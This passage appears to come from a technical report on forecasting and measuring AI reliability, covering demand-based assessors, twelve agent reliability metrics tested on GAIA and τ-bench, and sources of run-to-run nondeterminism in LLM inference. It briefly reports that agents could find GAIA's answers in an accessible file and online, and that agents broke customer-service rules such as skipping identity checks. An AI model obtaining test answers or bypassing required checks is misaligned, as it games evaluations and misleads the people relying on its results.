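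Consistent rating errors do little harm to forecasts. If GPT-4o rated every logic question one level too high, an assessor trained on its ratings would learn to associate success with higher numbers. Erratic ratings would do more harm because they would hide the relationship between ratings and success. An assessor trained on GPT-4o's ratings might also predict less accurately from another rater's.

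### From demands to abilities

The team ran 15 language models on all the questions and used the results to estimate each model's ability on each scale. It estimated the ability of Meta's Llama-3.1-405B on the scale for knowledge of natural sciences as follows.

1. Group the questions by how much scientific knowledge they demand.
2. Within each group, discard any question that has a higher rating on another scale. Otherwise a question with easy science and very hard logic could make the model look weak at science. This left 3,785 questions.
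3. Calculate the model's success rate at each level.
4. Fit an S-shaped (logistic) curve through those rates. The team also assumed a success rate of zero at level 20, to make sure that the curve eventually falls.
5. Read off the level at which the curve crosses 50%. That level is the model's ability, which in this case was 4.3.

An ability of 4.3 therefore means that the model gets about half of the questions at that level right, more of the easier ones and fewer of the harder ones. An average score changes with the mix of questions, but an ability should stay roughly the same. For example, Llama answered 62% of the selected science questions correctly, and Zhou and colleagues calculate that repeating the level-5 questions 500 times would lower this average to below 40% without changing the ability of 4.3. Estimates of abilities above 5 are less certain because the test contains very few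 good questions that hard and the estimates rely on extending the curve.

A model's 18 abilities form its ability profile, and comparing this profile with a question's demands gives a rough forecast of whether the model will answer correctly. A 14-billion-parameter model from the Chinese company DeepSeek had abilities of 4.5 in quantitative reasoning, 4.3 in logical reasoning and 4.2 in inductive reasoning. A typical question in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, has demands of only 2, 1 and 0 on those scales, and the model answered 90.5% of that set correctly. The harder half of OlymMATH, an olympiad-level set, has demands of around 4 and sometimes 5, and the model scored only 13.3% on it.

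The profile also helps to explain why the same model scored lower on GPQA, a science benchmark, than on the easier half of OlymMATH (59.1% versus 61.8%), although GPQA requires less reasoning. Zhou and colleagues attribute the difference to how much knowledge of natural and applied sciences GPQA requires.

To make precise forecasts, the team trained an assessor for each model directly on the 19 numbers that describe each question and on whether the model had answered it correctly, instead of using the profiles. Each assessor was a random forest, which is a collection of many decision trees. Each tree is a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether the logic rating is above 3, and the forest combines the trees' answers into one probability that the model will answer correctly.

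### Forecasts for familiar and unfamiliar tasks

The team compared this assessor with two others. One was a random forest that used GloVe, a standard way of representing words as lists of numbers, instead of the demand ratings. The other was a small Llama language model it had trained to predict success from the question's text.

They tested all three assessors in increasingly difficult conditions. The test questions came first from the same tasks as the training questions, then from tasks left out of training, and finally from whole benchmarks left out of training.

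The table gives two numbers for each result. The first measures discrimination, the chance that the assessor gives a higher forecast to a randomly chosen success than to a randomly chosen failure. Guessing would score 0.5 and perfect discrimination 1. The second, in brackets, is the calibration error, the average gap between the forecast probability and the actual success rate. Both are averages over the 15 models, with more weight on the more accurate ones.

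| Test questions | Demand ratings | GloVe word data | Trained Llama model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar tasks | 0.84 (0.01) | 0.81 (0.03) | 0.84 (0.04) |
| New tasks | 0.81 (0.02) | 0.74 (0.05) | 0.79 (0.08) |
| New benchmarks | 0.75 (0.04) | 0.48 (0.11) | 0.69 (0.12) |

On familiar tasks, the demand ratings distinguished successes from failures no better than the trained Llama model, though they were better calibrated. Their advantage grew as the questions became less familiar, and on new benchmarks the GloVe assessor did slightly worse than guessing. Once GPT-4o had rated the questions, training the demand-based assessor took four seconds per model on a laptop processor, compared with 300 hours on a graphics processor for the Llama assessor.

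A model's average score, the usual measure of performance, gives the same forecast for every question, so its discrimination is 0.5. More cases pass a high threshold when an assessor has better discrimination.

GPT-4o was the easiest model to forecast on familiar tasks, with a discrimination of 0.88. It was also the easiest for the other two assessors to forecast, and they didn't use GPT-4o's ratings of the questions, so the result probably isn't due to GPT-4o rating as hard the questions it was bad at. OpenAI's o1 answered more questions correctly than GPT-4o (84% against 71%) but was harder to forecast, especially on new benchmarks, where the discrimination was 0.71 for o1 and 0.83 for GPT-4o.

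In *Scales++*, another team (Bean, Seedat and colleagues, 2025) used 16 of the scales to pick small, varied samples of benchmark questions. They ran each model on only the sample and estimated its score on the full set. With 0.25% of the questions from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a collection of six benchmarks, their estimates were off by an average of 3.2 percentage points. This is evidence that the ratings capture something useful about the questions, but the team estimated average scores, not single answers.

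The main objection to assessors is that they learn from past cases, so distribution shift can mislead them just as it misleads the systems they assess. The fall in discrimination from 0.84 to 0.75 shows that this affects even the best of the three. Zhou and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to gaps in their 20 benchmarks, which don't cover every combination of demands and contain few questions hard enough to defeat the strongest models. They expect a broader set of questions to make forecasts as good for new tasks as for familiar ones. That is plausible but still a hypothesis, and the scales will need higher levels as models improve.

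Small calibration errors also matter more at high thresholds. The calibration error on new benchmarks was 3.7 percentage points before rounding. If a forecast of 99% were too high by that much, the true success rate would be 95.3%, and the user would see nearly five times as many failures as expected. The error near 99% could be smaller or larger than this average, so an operator who needs a threshold that high would have to measure the error there.

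The study also tested only whether language models answered written questions correctly. Zhou and colleagues encourage others to write safety rubrics and to cover robots and systems that handle images. An assessor for driverless taxis would need its own trip records, and if these included no flooded roads, it would have little basis for forecasting a trip on one. A cautious operator could refuse any trip unlike those in the records, but this would reduce the taxis' operating range.

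## The case for treating reliability as a separate engineering target

An assessor can help an operator avoid a system's failures, but it doesn't make the system more dependable. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) argue that developers should measure reliability separately from capability and work on it directly. They study agents, programs that use a language model to carry out a task through a series of actions, such as searching the web or changing a booking. Developers usually judge an agent by its accuracy, the share of tasks it completes. But two equally accurate agents can differ in whether each one fails on the same tasks every time, whether rewording a request makes it fail and how much damage it does when it fails.

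Industries in which failures kill people have long looked at more than the average success rate. US aviation rules require flight-critical software to behave the same way every time and set a target of no more than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. Nuclear regulators model thousands of ways in which a reactor could fail. Rabanser and colleagues draw on these practices, and on those of the car and process industries, to split reliability into four dimensions:

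- Consistency is whether the system behaves the same way when the conditions are the same.
- Robustness is whether it keeps working when conditions change.
- Predictability, in their narrower sense of the word, is whether the system can recognise when it is likely to fail.
- Safety is how much harm it does when it fails.

They measure these with twelve metrics, each running from 0 to 1, where higher is better.

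### Consistency

To measure outcome consistency, the researchers run each of T tasks several times and calculate p̂_t, the share of runs on task t that succeed. The score is:

C_out = (1/T) Σ (2p̂_t − 1)²

One measure of consistency gives each task a score of (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeed. The score is 1 if every run has the same result and 0 if exactly half succeed, so an agent that succeeds on 80% of its runs scores 0.36. If the runs are independent, this agent has a 99.97% chance of succeeding at least once in five runs, but only about a 33% chance of succeeding in all five. Researchers call the chance of at least one success in k runs pass@k, and the chance that all k runs succeed pass^k. Pass@k matters to a programmer who can test several versions of a program and keep one that works, while pass^k matters to an airline whose agent handles the same kind of refund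 request all day.

An agent that always fails a task also has a consistency of 1 on it, so high consistency alone does not make an agent good. Consistency is useful for comparing agents of similar accuracy. Suppose one agent always completes the same 60 of 100 tasks, and another has a 60% chance of completing each task. Both have an accuracy of 60%, but the first has a consistency of 1 and the second 0.04. Over five runs, the first agent completes the same 60 tasks every time, while the second completes about 99 tasks at least once but only about 8 every time.

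With few runs, the score is also too high for erratic agents. If an agent has exactly a 50% chance of success on a task, its expected score over five runs is 0.2 instead of 0, because five runs can't split evenly and occasionally all agree by luck. According to Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the project's online results page, an earlier version of the formula made scores too low by giving every task with mixed results a 0, until four outside readers noticed the mistake.

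Two more metrics compare the actions an agent takes in different runs. The first compares the mix of actions, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions. The second compares their order, by counting the fewest actions to insert, delete or replace to turn one run into the other, and dividing by the length of the longer run. If an agent searches, reads, searches and writes in one run, and searches, searches, reads and writes in the next, the mix is identical and scores 1. Turning one order into the other takes two changes out of four actions, so the order scores 1 − 2/4, or 0.5. An auditor who has to check how an agent reached its decisions would want both scores to be high.

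The last consistency metric, resource consistency, measures how much the cost, time and number of calls to outside software vary between runs. It is e^(−v), where v is the average ratio of the standard deviation to the mean. If the standard deviation is on average half the mean, the score is about 0.61.

### Robustness

Each robustness metric is the agent's accuracy under changed conditions divided by its normal accuracy, with a maximum of 1. If accuracy falls from 60% to 48%, the score is 0.8. The three metrics differ in what the researchers change:

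- For fault robustness, they make the agent's tools fail, for example by timing out or returning a server error.
- For environment robustness, they change the format of the data without changing its meaning, for example by renaming a field or turning "14:00:00" into "2:00 PM".
- For prompt robustness, they reword the request. GPT-4o wrote the new versions in the style of real users, with typos and abbreviations, such as "population of capital of the country w/ eiffel tower?"

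Because these ratios compare totals, they can miss changes in which tasks the agent completes. An agent that completes 60 tasks before the rewording and a different 60 afterwards would score a perfect 1.

### Predictability

After each task, the researchers ask the agent how confident it is, from 0 to 100, that it succeeded. They sort the N answers into groups of similar confidence. In group b there are n_b answers, with an average confidence of c̄_b and an actual success rate of ȳ_b. The calibration error is the average gap between the two, weighted by the size of the group:

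calibration error = Σ (n_b/N) |ȳ_b − c̄_b|

The calibration metric is 1 minus this error. Suppose an agent states 90% confidence on 60 tasks and succeeds on 45 of them (75%), and states 50% confidence on another 40 and succeeds on 20 (50%). Its calibration error is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.09, so the agent scores 0.91.

They measure discrimination in the same way as for the assessors, by comparing every success with every failure:

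discrimination = (pairs in which the success had the higher confidence) / (successes × failures)

An agent that succeeds on 70% of tasks and always states 70% confidence is well calibrated, but its owner can't use that confidence to discriminate between successes and failures. An agent that states 40% confidence for every success and 30% for every failure is badly calibrated, but its owner can use those numbers to separate the two perfectly.

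The last metric is 1 minus the Brier score, which reflects both calibration and discrimination. Rabanser and colleagues use it alone to score the whole dimension. The dimension's score therefore depends on accuracy, although they describe their metrics as independent of it. The agent that always states 70% scores 0.79. If its accuracy rose to 80% and it always stated 80%, it would score 0.84 without getting any better at spotting its own failures.

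Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash completed 79.2% of the tasks in one of the tests, so it would have scored 0.84 by stating 79.2% confidence every time. Its actual confidence scores earned 0.80, which is among the better results but still below 0.84.

These confidence scores also come too late to prevent a failure. People who use leading models through standard interfaces can't see the models' internal calculations, but an assessor like those of Zhou and colleagues doesn't need them. Rabanser and colleagues therefore go too far when they defend self-assessment as the only method available to these users.

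### Why safety is left out of the average

To score safety, GPT-4o reads the record of each run and looks for broken rules, such as refunding the wrong amount or skipping an identity check. Compliance, S_comp, is the share of tasks with no violation. For each of the other tasks, the researchers take the worst violation and give it a weight of 0.25 (low severity), 0.5 (medium) or 1 (high). The harm metric, S_harm, is 1 minus the average of these weights. The two combine as follows:

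safety = 1 − (1 − S_comp)(1 − S_harm)

An agent that breaks a rule in 10% of tasks, with an average severity of 0.5, scores 1 − 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.95.

The overall reliability score is the plain average of consistency, robustness and predictability. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out and recommend treating it as a separate hard limit, because the worst violations are rare and averaging would hide them. For example, an agent that causes a catastrophe in 1% of tasks would have a safety score of 0.99. If it averaged 0.80 on the other three dimensions, including safety would raise its overall score to about 0.85.

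The safety score has a milder form of the same problem, since it multiplies how often violations happen by how bad they are. Trivial violations in 4% of tasks would also score 0.99. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 0.96 for safety in a customer-service test, although it broke a rule in 6.4% of runs, with an average severity between medium and high. An airline would need to see the violation rate and the average severity separately, and preferably a count of the severe cases.

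### The tests

The team tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026, on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 questions that require an agent to browse the web, read files and combine several steps. People typically answer over 90% of them correctly. In τ-bench, an agent serves a simulated airline customer and changes bookings in a database. Other researchers had found errors in 24 of its 50 airline tasks, so the team used only the remaining 26.

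Removing the faulty tasks raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy from 52.8% on the full set to 71.8% on the verified set, and its predictability score from 0.56 to 0.78. An agent that is right and confident looks overconfident if the answer key is wrong. The team also had to stop agents from finding the GAIA answers, which were in a file they could open and on several websites.

The protocol requires five runs of every task, five rewordings of each request, and simulated faults in 20% of tool calls. Where possible, the researchers set the temperature, which controls the randomness of a model's word choice, to zero, but the models' behaviour still varied for other reasons, such as rounding differences on busy servers. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, don't let users change this setting. Some of their inconsistency may therefore come from random sampling,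 which makes them harder to compare with older models.

### Small gains, unevenly spread

Rabanser and colleagues find that overall reliability improved only slightly over 24 months of progress, with moderate gains on τ-bench and hardly any on GAIA. The table compares older and newer models from the same companies. Its data come from Princeton University's *Provider* page for Google and its pages *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* and *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*.

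| Model and benchmark | Accuracy | Outcome consistency | Calibration | Discrimination | Prompt robustness | Overall reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, GAIA | 52.5% | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.78 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, GAIA | 76.2% | 0.83 | 0.79 | 0.72 | 0.86 | 0.82 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, GAIA | 46.7% | 0.73 | 0.63 | 0.77 | 0.69 | 0.74 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash, GAIA | 79.2% | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.57 | 0.88 | 0.84 |
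| Gemini 2.5 Pro, τ-bench | 71.8% | 0.66 | 0.77 | 0.67 | 0.79 | 0.81 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, τ-bench | 82.1% | 0.79 | 0.83 | 0.57 | 0.84 | 0.86 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, τ-bench | 59.0% | 0.73 | 0.60 | 0.53 | 0.83 | 0.72 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash, τ-bench | 80.8% | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.52 | 0.92 | 0.86 |
| GPT-5.2, τ-bench | 60.3% | 0.79 | 0.73 | 0.57 | 0.87 | 0.81 |
| GPT-5.5, τ-bench | 79.5% | 0.83 | 0.89 | 0.72 | 1.00 | 0.89 |

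Comparing raw gains exaggerates the contrast between accuracy and reliability, because reliability scores occupy a narrower range. Averaged over both benchmarks, the 15 agents' accuracy ranges from 17% to 80%, but their reliability only from 0.69 to 0.87. A fairer comparison is how much each generation reduced the shortfall from a perfect score. On GAIA, Gemini 3.1 Pro made half as many errors as its predecessor, but its shortfall in reliability was only about 18% smaller. On τ-bench, GPT-5.5 made 48% fewer errors than GPT-5.2, and its shortfall in reliability was about 40% smaller. Reliability gains therefore clearly lag accuracy gains on GAIA's open-ended tasks, but the lag is much weaker on τ-bench's structured tasks.

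A model can also be consistent on one kind of task and erratic on another. GPT-5.5 scores 0.84 for consistency on τ-bench but only 0.61 on GAIA, according to Princeton University's *Agent* page for the model. The Princeton team reports that neither GPT-5.5 nor Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 was more reliable on GAIA than its predecessor.

Calibration improved in every pair in the table, but discrimination fell in all four Gemini pairs. On GAIA, Gemini 3.5 Flash scores 0.57 for discrimination, compared with 0.77 for its predecessor. An operator who wanted to send doubtful answers to a person for checking would find the newer model's confidence scores less useful, although the model would give fewer wrong answers.

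Rewording prompts reduced agents' accuracy more than tool failures did. On Princeton University's *Benchmark* page for GAIA, 14 of the 15 agents score at least 0.95 for fault robustness, while prompt robustness ranges from 0.66 to 1. The agent with the highest overall reliability on GAIA scores 0.77 for prompt robustness, which implies that casual phrasing cut its accuracy from 68.5% to about 53%.

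Rabanser and colleagues find it counterintuitive that agents cope with technical faults but struggle with changes in wording. This may be partly because their fault test is mild. In their published code, the test software itself retries a failed call up to three times, with recovery chances of 30%, 50% and 70%. With an initial failure rate of 20%, only about 2% of calls (0.2 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3) would return an error to the agent.

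They also report that agents choose similar actions from run to run but vary the order, which they see as a weakness in planning. By their formulas, however, the score for order can never exceed the score for the mix of actions, so only the size of the gap is informative. On GAIA, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.61 for order and 0.81 for the mix.

Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. In the table, each Flash model, Google's smaller and cheaper type, matches or beats the Pro model of its generation on outcome consistency. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models vary more because they have more ways to solve a problem, but they did not test this explanation. Consistent failure explains some of the pattern, since an agent that fails the same tasks every time counts as consistent. The weakest agent on GAIA, with 12.9% accuracy, ties for the highest outcome consistency,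 at 0.84. But consistent failure can't explain the whole pattern, because Gemini 3.5 Flash was also more accurate than Gemini 3.1 Pro on GAIA.

Small differences on τ-bench deserve little weight. The protocol calls for five runs per task, but the published τ-bench figures seem to come from three. All the accuracies in the table match whole numbers of successes out of 78 (26 tasks × 3 runs), and most don't match any whole number out of 130 (26 × 5). If there were only three runs, GPT-5.5 leads GPT-5.2 in outcome consistency because it had mixed results on five tasks instead of six. GPT-5.5 would have completed 23 or 24 of the 26 tasks at least once, but only 18 or 19 every time.

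### Would enough capability make reliability redundant?

Rabanser and colleagues see little practical relevance in a possible objection to treating reliability separately, that developers should simply keep making models more capable, because current agents are far from perfect on realistic tasks and researchers keep designing harder ones. They accept that the objection holds for perfect accuracy, since an agent that never fails is perfectly consistent and can be perfectly calibrated by always stating 100% confidence.

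The objection does get stronger as accuracy approaches 100%. An agent with accuracy a (above 50%) has an outcome consistency of at least (2a − 1)², and exactly that if it is equally likely to succeed on every task. This minimum is 0.36 at 80% accuracy but 0.96 at 99%, so highly accurate agents can't differ much on this metric.

Systems that rarely fail can still differ in whether their failures follow a pattern that users can avoid, as the fog car's did. Also, even a perfect benchmark score covers only the conditions tested. Rabanser and colleagues point out that an agent can do very well on a benchmark and much worse after a minor change in the input.

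They also answer the objection that more reliability, in their sense, is not always desirable. A brainstorming tool should not produce the same ideas every time, and an agent that always follows the same steps may adapt badly to an obstacle. They let users drop or reweight any metric that conflicts with their purpose. This is sensible, but it means no single overall score can rank agents for every use.

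### What a reliability engineer would still want to know

In engineering, reliability is the probability that a system will work without failure for a stated period under stated conditions. Rabanser and colleagues do not offer such a probability for agents. They argue that it requires an agreed meaning of failure, a known mix of demands and fixed operating conditions, and that agents lack all three. They present their metrics as a first step and note that software engineers also counted defects before they had formal models of reliability.

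Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, are more optimistic about using the established methods now. They consider a reliability claim meaningful if it comes with a definition of failure, a description of the operating conditions and documented evidence. An airline might be unable to say how reliable its agent is in general, but it could say how reliably the agent handles refund requests in English through the current booking system. This resembles the operating range of Zhou and colleagues, except that Pan, Hong and Xie also want the claim to cover a stated period.

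Pan and colleagues would also count a correct answer as a failure if it follows from invalid reasoning, and count it as a success when a system recognises that it lacks support for an answer and passes the question to a person. GAIA scores only the final answer, so an agent that declines to answer gets no more credit than one that makes something up.

The Princeton team acknowledges other limits. The two benchmarks cover a small part of what agents do, and the team tested only one scaffold (the software that connects a model to its tools) on each. A language model judged the safety violations and may have misjudged some. Setting the temperature to zero may make agents look more consistent than they are in use. Princeton CITP, the university's technology-policy centre, called the findings preliminary in a response to the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, though in line with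 a growing number of reports from the field.

This kind of evidence also goes out of date. Pan and colleagues say that developers must retest the affected parts whenever the model, instructions, tools or policies change. As of 25 November 2026, the Princeton tracker had added no models since the final paper and had not evaluated Claude Opus 4.8. An operator using a model released after May 2026 would have to run the tests again.

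## Whether run-to-run variation can be removed

Many agents in the Princeton tests completed a task on one run and failed it on the next. This variation in language models has two main causes. Developers deliberately have software draw each word at random, and computers round numbers in ways that depend on what else they are processing. Engineers can now control both, though doing so slows the system somewhat. The same input then always gives the same output, but the system still isn't predictable, because people mostly give it inputs that nobody has tried before.

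### Sampling and temperature

The probabilities from which software draws each token (a word or piece of a word) come from scores that the language model computes:

p_i = e^(z_i/T) / Σ_j e^(z_j/T)

Here z_i is the score of token i, and T is the temperature, a setting that controls how much the scores matter. In the earlier example of "take the tablets with", suppose the probabilities at a temperature of 1 are 0.6 for "water", 0.3 for "food" and 0.1 for "milk". At a temperature of 0.5 these become 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02, so the model picks "water" more often. At 2 they become 0.47, 0.33 and 0.19. As the temperature approaches zero, the probability of "water" approaches 1. The formula is undefined at zero, so at that setting software always takes the highest-scoring token, which researchers call greedy decoding.

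Operators can also exclude unlikely words. *Stochastic CHAOS* (Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026) describes two common methods. Top-k sampling keeps only the k most probable tokens, and top-p sampling keeps the smallest set whose combined probability exceeds p. With p set to 0.8, the software would drop "milk" and choose between "water" and "food".

The random draws normally come from a formula that starts from a number called the seed, and the same seed produces the same draws. A fixed seed should therefore make answers repeatable even at a high temperature, as long as the model computes the same probabilities each time.

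### Why answers differ at temperature zero

In practice, a language model's probabilities vary slightly between runs. Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits, so they round the results of additions. With three digits, 1,230 + 23.4 comes to 1,250 instead of 1,253.4. The order of addition can therefore change the result. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0 because the 0.1 is lost to rounding, but 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1. The model does many additions to calculate its probabilities, so a different order can change them slightly.

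He and Thinking Machines Lab (2025) multiplied the same two large tables of numbers 1,000 times on a graphics processor (GPU) and got exactly the same result every time. Their paper, *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, shows that a common explanation for run-to-run variation is mostly wrong. That explanation is that a GPU does many sums at once and combines them in whatever order they finish.

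One explanation for run-to-run variation is that the number of requests a server is handling changes. To save time, the server processes several users' requests together in a batch, and its software splits up the sums in whichever way is fastest for that batch. *CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with four numbers to add and two processors. If there is only one request, the processors share it and compute (a + b) + (c + d). If there are four requests, each processor takes whole requests and adds a + b + c + d from left to right.

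The server is therefore deterministic, in that the same set of requests always produces the same set of answers. But a user can't see the other requests in the batch, so the variation looks like chance to them. An operator who recorded every batch could in principle explain it.

Thinking Machines Lab measured run-to-run variation by sending the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to Qwen3-235B, a large open-weight model, at temperature zero. The model produced 80 different answers, each 1,000 tokens long, and the most common appeared 78 times. All the answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, up to the place of Feynman's birth. Then 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City". Both are correct, so this first difference was harmless.

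The lab then rewrote the operations that involve long sums so that they always add in the same order, whatever the batch size. All 1,000 answers were then identical. In a test on a smaller model, 1,000 short answers took 26 seconds with the normal software, 55 with the first repeatable version and 42 with an improved version, which is still about 60% longer than with the normal software.

### What repeatability costs, and who offers it

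Open-source developers quickly adopted the fix. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a deterministic mode for SGLang, a program for running language models on servers. The mode builds on the lab's work. Another such program, vLLM, has a similar mode.

These deterministic modes don't remove all the variation. *Vosti* (Qin, Du and colleagues, 2026) tested two configurations of each program's mode, comparing the models' complete lists of scores bit by bit while changing the batch, the way the server divided up long prompts, and other details that should make no difference. With Llama-3.1-8B, three of the four configurations produced matching scores every time. With Google's Gemma3-4B, all four had mismatches in every type of test. A mismatch in the last digit of a score often leaves the chosen word unchanged, so these results don't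 show how many answers would differ.

Qin and colleagues also built a system, Vosti, with a computer-checked proof that its scores for a request do not depend on how the server schedules the work. Its results matched in all 5,488 comparisons across seven models. It generated text faster than vLLM's deterministic mode but slower than either program's ordinary mode.

Loss of speed is the main obstacle to wider use of repeatable operations. In one test in *LLM-42* (2026), adding a single request that needed a repeatable answer to ten that didn't cut the speed of the whole batch by 56%. Zhao and colleagues found a faster method. They process each prompt alone, then fill every later batch to the same size with dummy entries, which keeps the order of the sums the same. One step of text generation for 32 requests took 19.4 milliseconds normally, 32.6 with their method and 88.4 with operations whose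 results don't depend on batch size. The Chinese developer DeepSeek says in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) that it has built repeatable operations with minimal loss of speed, so speed may soon be much less of an obstacle.

Even then, the guarantee covers only one setup. Zhao and colleagues exclude changes in hardware, software version and number format from theirs. The hardware exclusion matters because Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) found in *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* that changing the number or version of the GPUs can also change a model's answers under greedy decoding.

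The large commercial providers promise less repeatability. Google Cloud's *Content generation parameters* describes a fixed seed as a "best effort" and does not guarantee identical output. Microsoft gives a similar warning about the OpenAI models it hosts, even when the seed and the identifier for the server's configuration stay the same. Some providers are also removing sampling controls or discouraging their use. According to OpenRouter, a service that sells access to many companies' models, Anthropic removed the sampling settings from Claude Opus 4.7. Google's *Gemini 3 デベロッパー ガイド*, the Japanese edition of its developer guide, strongly recommends leaving the temperature at 1. An organisation that needs exact repeatability will therefore probably have to run an open-weight model itself and keep the hardware and software unchanged.

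### How a rounding error becomes a different answer

Most rounding errors don't change the output, because the top-scoring word usually leads by a clear margin. In an example from Joshi and colleagues, a recipe calls for "sugar, flour, and", and the model gives "eggs" a probability of 0.500 and "butter" 0.499. A tiny change in the scores can reverse their order, and the rest of the answer may then differ as well.

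Longer answers are more likely to vary between runs. If each token has a 1 in 1,000 chance of changing between runs, about 10% of 100-token answers will change somewhere (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰), compared with 63% of 1,000-token answers.

Several researchers have compared this process to chaos. A chaotic system, such as the weather, follows fixed rules, but a small initial difference δ₀ grows exponentially, to roughly δ₀e^(λt) after t steps, where λ is positive. If λ is 0.3, a difference of 10⁻¹⁰ grows to 1 in about 77 steps.

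Jaca, Török and Benedek (2026), in *Chaos in reason*, looked for chaos in ordinary text generation. They ran a small reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, with greedy decoding and disturbed the numbers that represent the prompt by a total of 0.00025 to 0.0005, close to the rounding limit of the model's 16-bit arithmetic. In about 90% of pairs of runs, the texts matched for a while, then differed by one word and quickly separated. Because the researchers added the disturbance deliberately, the 90% figure doesn't measure how often answers change in normal use. The gap between runs also grew in jumps instead of smoothly, so the comparison with chaos is suggestive but inexact.

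Islam, Villarreal and colleagues (2026), in *Numerical Instability and Chaos*, studied what happens before a word changes in Llama-3.1-8B and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B. Very small disturbances usually vanished in rounding, and large ones had roughly the effect that the mathematics predicts. For disturbances of intermediate size, rounding errors dominated. The researchers then adjusted Llama's input for "The capital of France is" until two next words were almost tied, and tried a grid of disturbances spaced 10⁻¹⁰ apart. About 16% of neighbouring points on the grid gave different top words. Normally the top word has a clear lead on this prompt, so the experiment shows how erratic the choice is near a tie, but not how often near-ties occur. Islam and colleagues also attribute many failures in teams of AI agents to rounding, but they didn't test any such teams.

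In *Chaos and bifurcations in continuous language-model feedback*, Jones (2026) studied an artificial feedback loop in models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. The loop fed each model a weighted average of all the possible next words instead of a single chosen word. Depending on the temperature and other settings, it either settled into repeating text or became chaotic. In the smallest model, changing only how requests were grouped into batches changed the text of 173 of 192 chaotic loops but only 7 of 192 repeating ones. When Jones kept the size of the computation fixed, every pair of runs matched exactly.

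Those percentages don't apply to chatbots, because chatbots feed one chosen word back into the model. Jones also tested ordinary greedy decoding by giving 256 school mathematics problems to Qwen2.5-7B, first in batches of 16 and then in batches of 8. Only 2.3% of the answers changed.

Three reasoning models, which Jones ran with random draws, were less stable. The same change of batch altered between 10% and 22% of their answers, even though Jones had fixed the draws for each step. In all 132 cases where the answer changed, the model had reached its length limit in at least one of the two runs, while the other 477 answers that finished within the limit both times stayed the same. Variation may mainly affect problems a model is struggling with, but a limit also cuts off solutions that might have reached the same answer. After Jones raised one model's reasoning limit to 4,096 steps, the change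 of batch still altered 17% of its answers on a smaller set of problems.

### Repeatable but still unpredictable

Suppose a chatbot has a 70% chance of answering each question of a certain kind correctly, and chance alone decides each time. The best forecast that any given answer will be correct is 0.7, and the average squared error of that forecast is 0.21. If the operator then fixes the seed and makes the arithmetic repeatable, the chatbot gives the same answer every time it is asked the same question. That answer is right for about 70% of the questions and wrong for the rest.

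Someone who has already checked the chatbot's answer to a question can now predict it perfectly. For a new question, the best forecast is still 0.7 and the average error is still 0.21, unless the forecaster finds a pattern in the questions the chatbot gets wrong. The operator has turned aleatoric uncertainty into epistemic uncertainty without supplying the missing information. Running the chatbot in advance would reveal its answer, but someone would still have to check whether it was correct.

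A reworded question is a new input, even if its meaning is the same. In the Princeton GAIA tests, casual rewording made even the most reliable agent much less accurate. Islam and colleagues cite an earlier experiment by Kim, Yang and Jung (2024) in which assigning the model a persona turned 13.78% of its correct answers into wrong ones. Repeatable arithmetic would have ensured that each wording always got the same answer, but some wordings could still have got worse answers than others.

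Outside a test, an AI system rarely receives exactly the same input twice. An agent that searches the web may find different pages each day, and a customer may mistype a word. A driverless car never receives exactly the same camera images twice, so repeatable software alone would not have let Waymo predict which closed lanes its cars would enter.

Repeatability is still useful for finding out what went wrong. After an accident, an investigator with the recorded inputs and seed could replay the system's behaviour exactly, then change one input at a time to see which mattered. Developers can also check whether a software update, rather than chance, changed an answer. But Qin and colleagues note that their definition of determinism does not require correct output, so a system can meet it while making the same mistake every time.

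### The case for keeping some randomness

Joshi and colleagues argue that requiring one fixed answer per prompt hides a model's uncertainty. If a model gives two different answers to a medical question over ten runs, the disagreement is a warning. With greedy decoding and repeatable arithmetic, all ten answers would be the same, and a user might mistake that consistency for reliability.

Variation can also improve accuracy. A method called self-consistency samples several solutions to a problem and takes the most common answer. Suppose a question has two possible answers and each run is independent, with a 70% chance of being right. A majority of five runs will then be right 84% of the time. Five identical runs would be no more accurate than one. But voting lowers accuracy when the model is usually wrong. If each run has a 40% chance of being right, the majority is right only 32% of the time.

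Joshi and colleagues add that testers who look at only one answer per prompt will miss harmful answers that appear occasionally, and that if outputs are fixed, an attack that works once will work every time. The second point is true, but randomness gives little protection against someone who can keep trying. An attack that works 10% of the time has an 88% chance of working at least once in 20 independent attempts.

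These are good reasons to sample several answers, but not to keep the variation that comes from rounding. That variation depends on how busy the server is, and nobody can set its size or replay it. A repeatable server can still use a different seed for each run. An operator who records the seeds can compare many answers to the same question and later reproduce any of them exactly.

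## Why systems that pass the same tests diverge in new situations

Even when a system always gives the same answer to the same input, that answer depends on the rule the system learned in training. Training favours any rule that works on the training examples, and many rules usually work about equally well. Those rules can disagree about cases the examples did not cover. Held-out examples from the same collection can't distinguish the rules, because the rules mostly agree on those examples too.

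### Shortcuts

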